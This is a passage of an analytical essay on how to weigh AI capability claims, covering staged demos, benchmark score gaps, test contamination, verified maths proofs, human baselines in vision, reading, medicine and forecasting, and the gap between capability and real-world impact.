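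Other customers liked Devin more. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months*, a programmer writing as tuliren (2025) compared using it to having three to five interns per engineer and paid for a subscription for personal projects, but also wrote that such tools "fail at the slight increase in complexity". The two reports agree fairly well about Devin's ability but disagree about how useful an unreliable assistant is. Devin had opened about 161,000 pull requests on GitHub by 2026, according to Amplifying, so its misleading launch video didn't mean that the product had no future.

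### Fifty-three promotional videos

The Tesla, Google and Cognition videos are well known because somebody exposed them, so they can't show how common staging is. In *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026) examined a broader sample of 53 videos for 29 generative AI products released between August 2022 and July 2024. They chose mostly widely viewed videos on official YouTube channels and sorted the contents into six "hype patterns" and four responsible ones.

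The most common hype pattern, "Mystify AI", appeared in 50 of the 53 videos. It covers impressive results shown without the prompt that produced them, inflated claims such as "10x more efficient", talk of magic, and no mention of risks. One advertisement printed the slogan "the best Windows ever" in bold type and used tiny, pale letters for a notice that the screens were simulated. Only four videos had credits stating that the AI's output was unmodified, and Zhu and colleagues had no way to check these claims by the companies. Even if such a credit is accurate, viewers can't tell from it how many outputs the company threw away.

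A feature that appears in 94% of videos is almost useless for telling which products work, because those that do must have it nearly as often as those that don't. The rarer, responsible features may be more informative. Seventeen videos disclosed technical details, for example by showing the system working in a realistic setting. But Zhu and colleagues didn't test the products, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from their data or use it to tell which products disappoint. They also took a deliberately critical view, and their categories are broad enough that most videos contain both kinds of pattern. The study is still good evidence that advertisements leave out what a buyer needs to know.

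### Scores for versions the public couldn't use

A benchmark score reflects failures as well as successes, which makes it harder to stage than a video. But a company still decides which version of a model to test, how much computing power to give it and which results to publish.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, when other models managed about 2%. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI measured its score at about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). A similar gap appeared on ARC-AGI-1, a test made of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, although the same tester ran it both times (ARC Prize, 2025, *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*).

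| Test | o3 preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | About 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1, low computing power | 76% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, more computing power | 88% | 53% |

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, and that customers couldn't get as much computing power as the preview had used. Epoch AI had also used a larger set of FrontierMath problems than OpenAI. So OpenAI's FrontierMath figure wasn't necessarily false, but anyone who expected the released product to match it would have been disappointed. The figure was still an excellent indication of where AI was heading, since the best public score on FrontierMath was over 40% by the end of 2025.

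ARC Prize's tests also show how a tester can inflate a score by accident. At its highest reasoning setting, the released o3 returned answers for only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the score to about 30%. The easy tasks came back first, so the 37 were not a representative sample. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard, but a company promoting the model might have reported the 82%.

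When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the ARC Prize Foundation confirmed a score of 99.9% when Astra had a powerful harness, the set of tools that a model can use during a test. With the benchmark's standard harness it scored 63%, which was better than any other public model. Both scores are correct, and which one is relevant to a buyer depends on whether they will have the powerful harness. The rate at which Astra made things up is harder to interpret, because it comes from an internal OpenAI test that outsiders haven't seen and can't rerun as they can ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's announcement first gave the rate as 4.2%, then as 2%, then as 4.2% again, and two Stanford researchers complained that the company hadn't even disclosed the number of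 test items.

Meta made a more deliberate substitution with Llama 4. At the launch in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta stated in the announcement that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" (Willison, 2025), but it hadn't released that version. LMArena later said Meta should have made clearer that it was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The experimental version's answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). When LMArena tested the downloadable model, it ranked 32nd, as Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports.

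In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena had no specific rule against customised models. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. But The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was starting a rival company, so he had some reason to criticise Meta's models, but the ranking of the released version supports him.

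Meta had also selected among versions before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested on the site. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a random error of about ten points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so picking the best one also finds a better model, but separating quality from luck requires a fresh test of the winner. The votes also measure only part of what matters. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, not how it performs in long and consequential tasks.

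### When test questions leak

If a test's questions were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a 100-question test without having seen the answers, but 20 of the questions and their answers were in its training data. It gets those 20 right along with 40% of the other 80, for a score of 52%. Developers may not intend this, since people copy and discuss popular test questions online.

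Training a model on questions similar to those in the test is a milder form of the problem. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet described this as training on the public set, which is separate from the semi-private tasks used for the reported scores (quoted in Willison 2024). OpenAI said it hadn't trained the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI, which may explain some of the drop in score from the preview. Nobody outside the company can tell how much, because the model and the computing power changed at the same time.

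Test designers can protect their questions by keeping them secret, but then everyone else has to trust whoever holds them. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 FrontierMath problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was preparing to hold back. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement, and Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's involvement only around the time of the o3 announcement. Outsiders couldn't rule out that OpenAI had trained on the solutions, though having them doesn't mean that it did.

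Keeping a test's questions secret also makes its scores harder to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives the example of a model that raises the record from 30% to 60%. The new model might be reasoning at a much higher level, or the test might contain many problems that are easier than they look. People can't tell which explanation is right without reading the questions.

### OpenAI's claims about mathematics

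Mathematical proofs avoid much of this conflict between secrecy and openness because a reader can check a proof without an answer key or access to the system that found it. Two OpenAI announcements, made a year apart, show the difference.

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote about GPT-5's work on ten problems that were "listed as open". On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil deleted the post, according to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s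 latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*.

Bloom added that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was already useful and impressive, so the model had done valuable work that an executive misdescribed. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, saw the episode as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier".

Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had posed in 1946. This time OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the argument, and they wrote a companion paper explaining it. Bloom was one of them, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof*. A proof in ordinary prose needs this kind of review, which is slow. When OpenAI published attempts at a set of research problems in February 2026, it could say only, after hearing from experts, that at least five had a high chance of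 being correct.

On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus extremely sharply only for very short periods, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment. Yang (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, the next day and later put both versions online. The same announcement included a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science, also with a Lean proof, and a result in theoretical physics that specialists still had to review by hand.

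A Lean proof states the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier steps by fixed logical rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Anyone with a computer can download the file and repeat the check, and the result doesn't depend on the author's honesty, financial interests or past claims.

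Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author says it means. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone could prove this in Lean only for even numbers from 4 to 100 and publish the proof under the title "Goldbach's conjecture". A mathematician therefore still has to read the statement, the definitions and the list of assumptions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof. People also have to judge how much a theorem matters. Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he deeply felt the importance of several of OpenAI's August results, having spent years of graduate school on one of the problems.

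The Lean proof also doesn't show how OpenAI's model found the argument, how many attempts it made or whether people helped. Readers still depend on the company for that information. On 6 October OpenAI had released results on 372 problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 234, or 6% of the problems posed. It published the prompts for only ten of them.

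This is selection on a large scale, but it doesn't weaken the individual results. A correct proof is still correct after 4,000 failures, whereas a clip of a car driving well is weak evidence of how it will drive on the next journey. A mathematician who wants to know how likely the model is to solve their own problem can learn much more from the 6% figure than from the list of successes. Only 42% of the 372 came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

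Weil's false claim in 2025 was a poor guide to whether OpenAI's models would solve hard problems, but it was evidence that the company's executives sometimes announced results before checking them. That is a reason to distrust announcements made without proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on a call with reporters before publishing the proof, according to The Next Web. The result turned out to be right, but outsiders had only the company's word that day. Two mathematicians working on related problems had published their proofs with Lean versions that anyone could check. One company's history can't give a general likelihood ratio for past false claims, but it does show that a company can announce results carelessly and still have capable models.

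### What demonstrations are good for

One genuine success in a demonstration is enough to refute a claim that AI can't do something. Demonstrations matter most when no benchmark for the ability exists yet. Designing a benchmark takes time, and somebody has to suspect that an ability exists before building a test for it. The AI agents that wrote a browser and a C compiler in early 2026 impressed Ajeya Cotra partly because METR's tests had few tasks of that length.

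Chollet's reaction to OpenAI's o3 preview is a good example of taking a demonstration seriously. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The o3 preview then scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit, which Chollet called a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He was right that something had changed, even though the configuration was expensive and the public couldn't use it.

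A low success rate can also be good enough when failures do little harm and a user can recognise a success. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard 29 bad proofs and keep the thirtieth. An attacker trying to break into a computer system can likewise keep trying until one attempt works, which is why safety researchers care about abilities that work only occasionally. A demonstration that works one time in ten could therefore be important news about mathematics but nearly worthless as evidence about self-driving cars, because a passenger can't discard the bad journeys.

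### From edited video to independent replication

The table orders kinds of evidence by how much an outsider has to take on trust, from most to least.

| Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Edited video | What the company wants the system to do, and perhaps that parts of it worked once |
| Uncut recording with the exact instructions | The system completed this task at least once |
| Live attempt at a task that an outsider chose | Success on tasks of this kind probably isn't rare |
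| Company's score on a defined test, with its method | How often one version succeeds on those tasks, if the company reports honestly |
| Outsiders' test of a version the company lends them | That version really performs this well under those conditions |
| Public access | What customers get, on tasks they choose themselves |
| Replication by several independent groups | The result doesn't depend on one tester's choices |

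The ranking doesn't account for the amount of data. A customer has better access to an outsider's problem than the company's engineers had, but two attempts with a product are a tiny sample, and a well-documented company test with 500 tasks may be more informative. Evidence can also rank high for one claim and low for another. Anyone can use a Lean file to recheck the proof of a theorem, but not to verify a company's statement that its model worked alone.

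Stronger evidence usually comes later. Epoch AI tested the released o3 four months after OpenAI announced it, Answer.AI reported on Devin after ten months, and the testimony about Tesla's video came after nearly six years. Few people get paid to check claims about AI. In a survey reported in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, 78% of the AI researchers who answered wanted a community effort to do so, though only about a third of those surveyed chose to answer questions on the subject.

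Some systems never reach the bottom rows of the table. When a company withholds a model because it could be dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the best available evidence is a test by outsiders who were given access. The company chooses these testers and may limit what they can publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence about its research.

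## Announcements that AI has beaten humans on a benchmark

Even when outsiders have repeated a test, the score may mean little to a reader who doesn't know how well people do on it. Companies often supply that comparison by calling a system "superhuman". The word usually means the system's average score was higher than a human baseline, the score some group of people got on the same test.

To interpret a claim that AI has beaten humans on a benchmark, a reader needs to know who the humans were, how many took part, and what tools, time and motivation they had. It also matters whether the AI and the humans answered the same questions, how nearly correct answers were scored, and how closely the test resembles real work.

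An AI's ranking against humans can change greatly depending on which people it is compared with. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated US bar exam. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that this ranking relied on a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing it. The paper put the same score at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 48th percentile of those who passed.

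Comparing a system with individuals also sets a lower bar than comparing it with a group. Suppose people each get 70% of a test's yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of five people would get 84% right, so a model that scored 80% would beat the average person but not the group. Real people tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain from voting is usually smaller.

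Errors in a benchmark's answer key can favour the model. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a person who makes no mistakes scores 95%. A model trained on data from the same source as the answer key can learn to repeat the labellers' mistakes and score higher than that person.

### Images, reading and translation

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. In its best-known contest, systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that their system had an error rate of 4.94% and was the first to beat the human rate of 5.1%.

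The 5.1% was the error rate of one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, who ran the contest, reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015) that their main annotator, Karpathy, practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who practised on 100 images and labelled 258, got 12% wrong. About a quarter of Karpathy's errors came from not realising that a category existed, and more than a third from fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds.

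The 5.1% human error rate was measured on 1,500 images, so chance alone gives it a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points each way, roughly seven times Microsoft's lead. Kaiming He and his colleagues also warned that their result didn't show that machine vision was better than human vision in general, since their system still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects.

By the end of 2015 another Microsoft system had an error rate of 3.57%, so the lead over Karpathy soon became real. But in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people much more thoroughly and allowed for pictures with several correct labels. By that standard, the announcement came about five years early, because only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. Even then, people did better than the models on inanimate objects.

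The next famous announcement concerned reading. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and every answer is a phrase from the passage. In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba exactly matched the official answers 82.65% and 82.44% of the time, just above the human score of 82.3%. People still led by more than two points on the benchmark's other measure, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, but news outlets reported that machines could now read better than people.

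The human score on the SQuAD reading test came from comparing one crowd worker's answer to each question with other workers' answers. Most mismatches were over how many words to include, such as "monsoon trough" or "movement of the monsoon trough", not over what the passage meant. A system trained on tens of thousands of these answers can learn their usual length, which raises its exact-match score without improving its reading.

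In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang had already tested sixteen systems by adding a distracting sentence to each passage without changing the correct answer. The average score fell from 75% to 36%. In October 2018 Google's BERT model overtook people on both of SQuAD's measures, so this announcement was only nine months premature, at least as a claim about the test.

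Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that people who rated individual sentences saw no significant difference between the system's translations and a professional's. Microsoft published the translations, and within months two teams re-evaluated them and found the comparison flawed.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues pointed out that about half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, and text that a translator has already simplified is easier for a machine to translate. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine's. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to compare human and machine translations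 of both single sentences and whole articles. When judging accuracy, the translators significantly preferred the human versions of whole articles but showed no significant preference on single sentences. If a system translates a name in two different ways, for example, each sentence may look correct on its own.

### Reviews of human baselines

Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found similar faults in SQuAD and in SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which several systems had overtaken the human baseline. People and systems had often answered different sets of questions. On one task, people answered about a hundred questions and the systems more than three thousand. A human score of 90% on a hundred questions has a margin of error of about six points each way, larger than many of the leads that companies announce. The benchmarks'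 answer keys also contained errors, and their creators had disclosed little about how they recruited, trained and paid the human participants.

Two reviews in 2025 suggest that these faults are common. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues examined 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm claims of superhuman performance. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, but did not clearly define it. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models.

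Missing statistics are a serious problem when the lead is as small as Microsoft's on ImageNet, but they matter much less when one side scores twice as high as the other. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though it can still come from an unfair comparison.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a good test of how much the baseline matters, because Microsoft has published results against several baselines. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* introduced the system in 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported the company's claim that it diagnosed cases four times as accurately as physicians.

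*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test behind that figure. The test turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. The diagnostician, either a physician or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies only the information requested, and invents plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ran. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as correct because a diagnosis that close would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged.

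MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One, for example, keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another looks for evidence against the top one. The most accurate version, which combined the conclusions of several of these panels, got 85.5% of the cases right. Twenty-one general physicians with a median of 12 years' experience averaged 19.9%.

The physicians worked under several handicaps. Microsoft told them not to use search engines or other online sources, because they might have found the published cases and their answers. It also asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. All were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Each worked alone, while the AI system could pool the conclusions of several simulated panels.

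Even so, the best physician got only 41%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a simple prompt and none of Microsoft's additions, got 49.3%, and OpenAI's o3 got 78.6%. Most of the lead over physicians therefore came from the underlying model. A hospital deciding whether to pay for Microsoft's system should compare it with o3, which the best version beat by about 7 points. Other versions ordered far fewer expensive tests, and one matched o3's accuracy at less than a third of the estimated cost.

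In October 2026 Microsoft published a new study in *Science* that removed one of the physicians' handicaps. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that some physicians could now consult textbooks and online references. The study also added a set of more typical cases from emergency departments.

| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap in points | Ratio |
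|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, difficult cases, physicians without references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 66 | 4.3 |
| 2026, difficult cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 61 | 3.8 |
| 2026, difficult cases, physicians with references | 83% | 36% | 47 | 2.3 |
| 2026, more typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 | 1.7 |

The AI system's score hardly changes from row to row, so nearly all of the change in the gap comes from the physicians' scores. Access to references raised their score by 14 points. On the emergency cases, the gap was half what it had been in 2025 but still large. The physicians missed more than half of the diagnoses, while the AI system missed a fifth.

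Journalists could choose among these comparisons. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the tool as "more than twice as accurate", which matches the comparison with physicians who had references. The Korean article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gave both ratios but used the larger one, 3.7, in its subheading. Ratios also make a gap look bigger when the human score is low. If physicians scored 5% on a test and the AI system scored 20%, the ratio would be 4, although the system would be wrong four times out of five.

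Other tests of emergency diagnosis have found a smaller lead. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. The researchers gave the model each patient's profile and history, so it didn't have to decide what to ask. The two studies used different systems, cases and grading rules, so there is no way to tell which of these explains the difference.

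None of Microsoft's comparisons included specialists or hospital teams. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that no patient in the 2025 test was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they couldn't measure false alarms. False alarms can matter more than accuracy on hard cases. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a serious rare disease, and a system detects 83% of them but also wrongly reports the disease in 5% of everyone else. It will find about 8 of the 10 and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one warning in seven will be correct. The 5% is invented, but someone would have to measure the real figure before using such a system on ordinary patients.

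"Superhuman" is therefore a fair description of MAI-DxO's results against individual generalists on these cases. Microsoft's phrase "medical superintelligence" goes well beyond those results, and Microsoft AI used it again in the title of *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

### The dispute over ForecastBench

Forecasting has a recognised group of experts to compare AI with, but people still disagree about the baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions about the future. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from series such as share prices and interest rates. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events.

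On ForecastBench, AI systems first overtook ordinary people. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median member of the public once ranked second, behind the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions.

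That was earlier than most people had expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Some superforecasters added that an early win wouldn't mean much. One pointed out that with enough AI entries, at least one entry would eventually beat the human score by chance.

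Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and owns the trademark on the word, so it has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its objections are specific enough to check. Its *Not So Fast* complains that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, although discussion and updating are central to their method. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* quotes the institute confirming that newer AI systems and superforecasters haven't answered any of the same questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters couldn't do. Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. The institute itself had found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts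 and the prices in its prompts.

The institute had conceded some of this in its announcement. It warned that the comparison depended on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time, and that the results were more consistent with AI and humans being level than with AI being ahead. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reworked the market-question scores in a way that helps to test two of Good Judgment's objections. To compare forecasters who answered different questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's error from the forecaster's:

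adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score on the same questions

On the 57 market questions from 2024 with known answers, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. A negative adjusted score means the forecasters beat the market. ForecastBench then converts this score to an index on which higher is better.

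| Forecaster | Adjusted score | 95% interval | Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copies the price in the prompt | +0.0076 | – | 70.9 |

Copying market prices is a poor explanation for Cassi's result, because an entry that only copied them would score well below it. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and at least one cited the price when explaining a forecast. But the objection fits most of the other entries. Of the 527 that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been given. After allowing for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

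The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, but this seems to have had little effect on the comparison. Dominus reweighted the superforecasters' questions to match the mix that the AI systems had faced, and their adjusted score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The reweighting can't correct for everything that changed in two years, but it suggests that the humans are unlikely to have simply had harder questions.

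The intervals in the table are a bigger problem for the claim of "parity". They overlap almost completely, so Cassi's system might be somewhat better or somewhat worse than superforecasters. The institute's test found no significant difference (p = 0.41), but that doesn't show that there is none, especially with only 57 resolved market questions on the human side.

The index can also mislead readers who compare scores from different dates. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. ForecastBench recalculates the scale as new questions resolve, and the newer questions were harder for the market. A reader who compared Cassi's August score with the superforecasters' April score would wrongly conclude that people were still ahead.

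### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus runs the kind of contest that Good Judgment asks for, though with its own professional forecasters, known as Pros, instead of certified superforecasters. Between January and April 2026, ten Pros and a large field of AI bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then compared the two groups' pooled forecasts. The score for a yes-or-no question is:

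100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred, so a score below zero means that the Pros did better.

| Contest | Bots' average score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
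| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, while −1.3 means about 1% less. The Pros' lead in 2026 was too small to rule out luck. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as saying that its Pros had led in every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That was true of some earlier contests but not of this one.

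In early 2026, a team of bots came close to a team of people, but the best people were still better than the best bots. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and two bots narrowly beat the tenth. Pooling forecasts seems to have helped the bots more, possibly because the Pros could read one another's forecasts and had already absorbed their colleagues' best ideas. The Pros also had three days for each question, while the bots had 90 minutes but answered last and could use slightly fresher news.

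Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in July by extending a trend. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 on a Metaculus scale where top Pros score 36, which is weaker than the claim in his title.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market. The company says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The bank makes only about eight such decisions a year, so a short run of successes is weak evidence, and the company summarizing the results has a product to sell.

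These contests support the claim that AI nearly matches humans on short-term forecasting questions with clear answers. They provide little evidence about how well AI can forecast five years ahead or decide which questions a government or company should ask.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad has a ready-made human baseline. Each year, more than 600 of the world's best school mathematicians attempt the same six problems, worth seven points each, with a strong reason to do well. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. They matched an elite group of teenagers but did not beat the best of them, since 26 contestants scored higher, including five with full marks.

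Grading and working conditions still differed. The contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Contestants work alone with pen and paper, but an AI system can explore many solutions at once. The mathematician Terence Tao noted at the time that a team of students who would normally miss a bronze medal might reach gold if they had days to work, could discuss the problems and had a leader who submitted only their best answers. The year before, Google DeepMind's systems had earned a silver-medal score but needed up to three days for some of the problems.

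In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reported that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. The maximum score is 42, so AI could only tie with those seven. The Olympiad is therefore no longer hard enough to show whether AI is better than the best contestants, let alone professional mathematicians.

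### From superhuman scores to useful systems

The Olympiad result was a good sign of what would follow. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution fourteen months after the first gold-medal scores, although there had been sensible reasons to doubt that success on contest problems would carry over to research. Anyone who dismissed those scores because the contestants were schoolchildren would have forecast progress less accurately than someone who took them as evidence of rapid improvement.

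In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two of the most successful champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy! on questions it hadn't seen. IBM then promoted Watson for cancer care. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project, then shelved it without having used the system to treat patients. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022. Watson's win showed that it could recall facts from clues, but oncologists also have to make sense of incomplete records and choose between treatments whose effects are uncertain.

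The difference may lie partly in how easily people can check the results. A mathematician can verify a proof however the system found it, so progress on contest problems could become useful as soon as the systems solved harder problems. A doctor often can't verify a recommendation until the patient has recovered or got worse. SQuAD falls between the two. The systems that won in January 2018 had never needed to recognise when a passage didn't contain the answer, which they would have to do with real documents. A second version of the benchmark added such questions that June, and a strong system that had scored 86% on the original scored 66% on the new version.

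A system can also be useful without performing as well as people. Hundreds of millions of people were using machine translation before Microsoft claimed parity, because a rough translation that is free and instant is often better than none. Similarly, an AI forecaster slightly worse than a Metaculus Pro could be valuable to someone who has a thousand questions and can't afford professionals.

No published trial has tested MAI-DxO on real patients. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. The study would include the ordinary complaints missing from the 2025 cases, but researchers would have to follow patients after diagnosis to show that they recover faster or live longer.

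## Claims about capability and claims about deployment or impact

Microsoft's diagnostic scores support a capability claim, which is a claim about what a system can do in tests. "AI will shorten hospital waiting lists" is an impact claim, which is about what happens once people use the system. Many bold statements about AI make both kinds of claim, and speakers often present evidence of capability as if it were also evidence of impact.

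### The stages from a test score to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion, according to a summary in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, split diffusion into early adoption and a later period of adaptation. Adding economic statistics at the end makes five stages.

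| Stage | In a law firm | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
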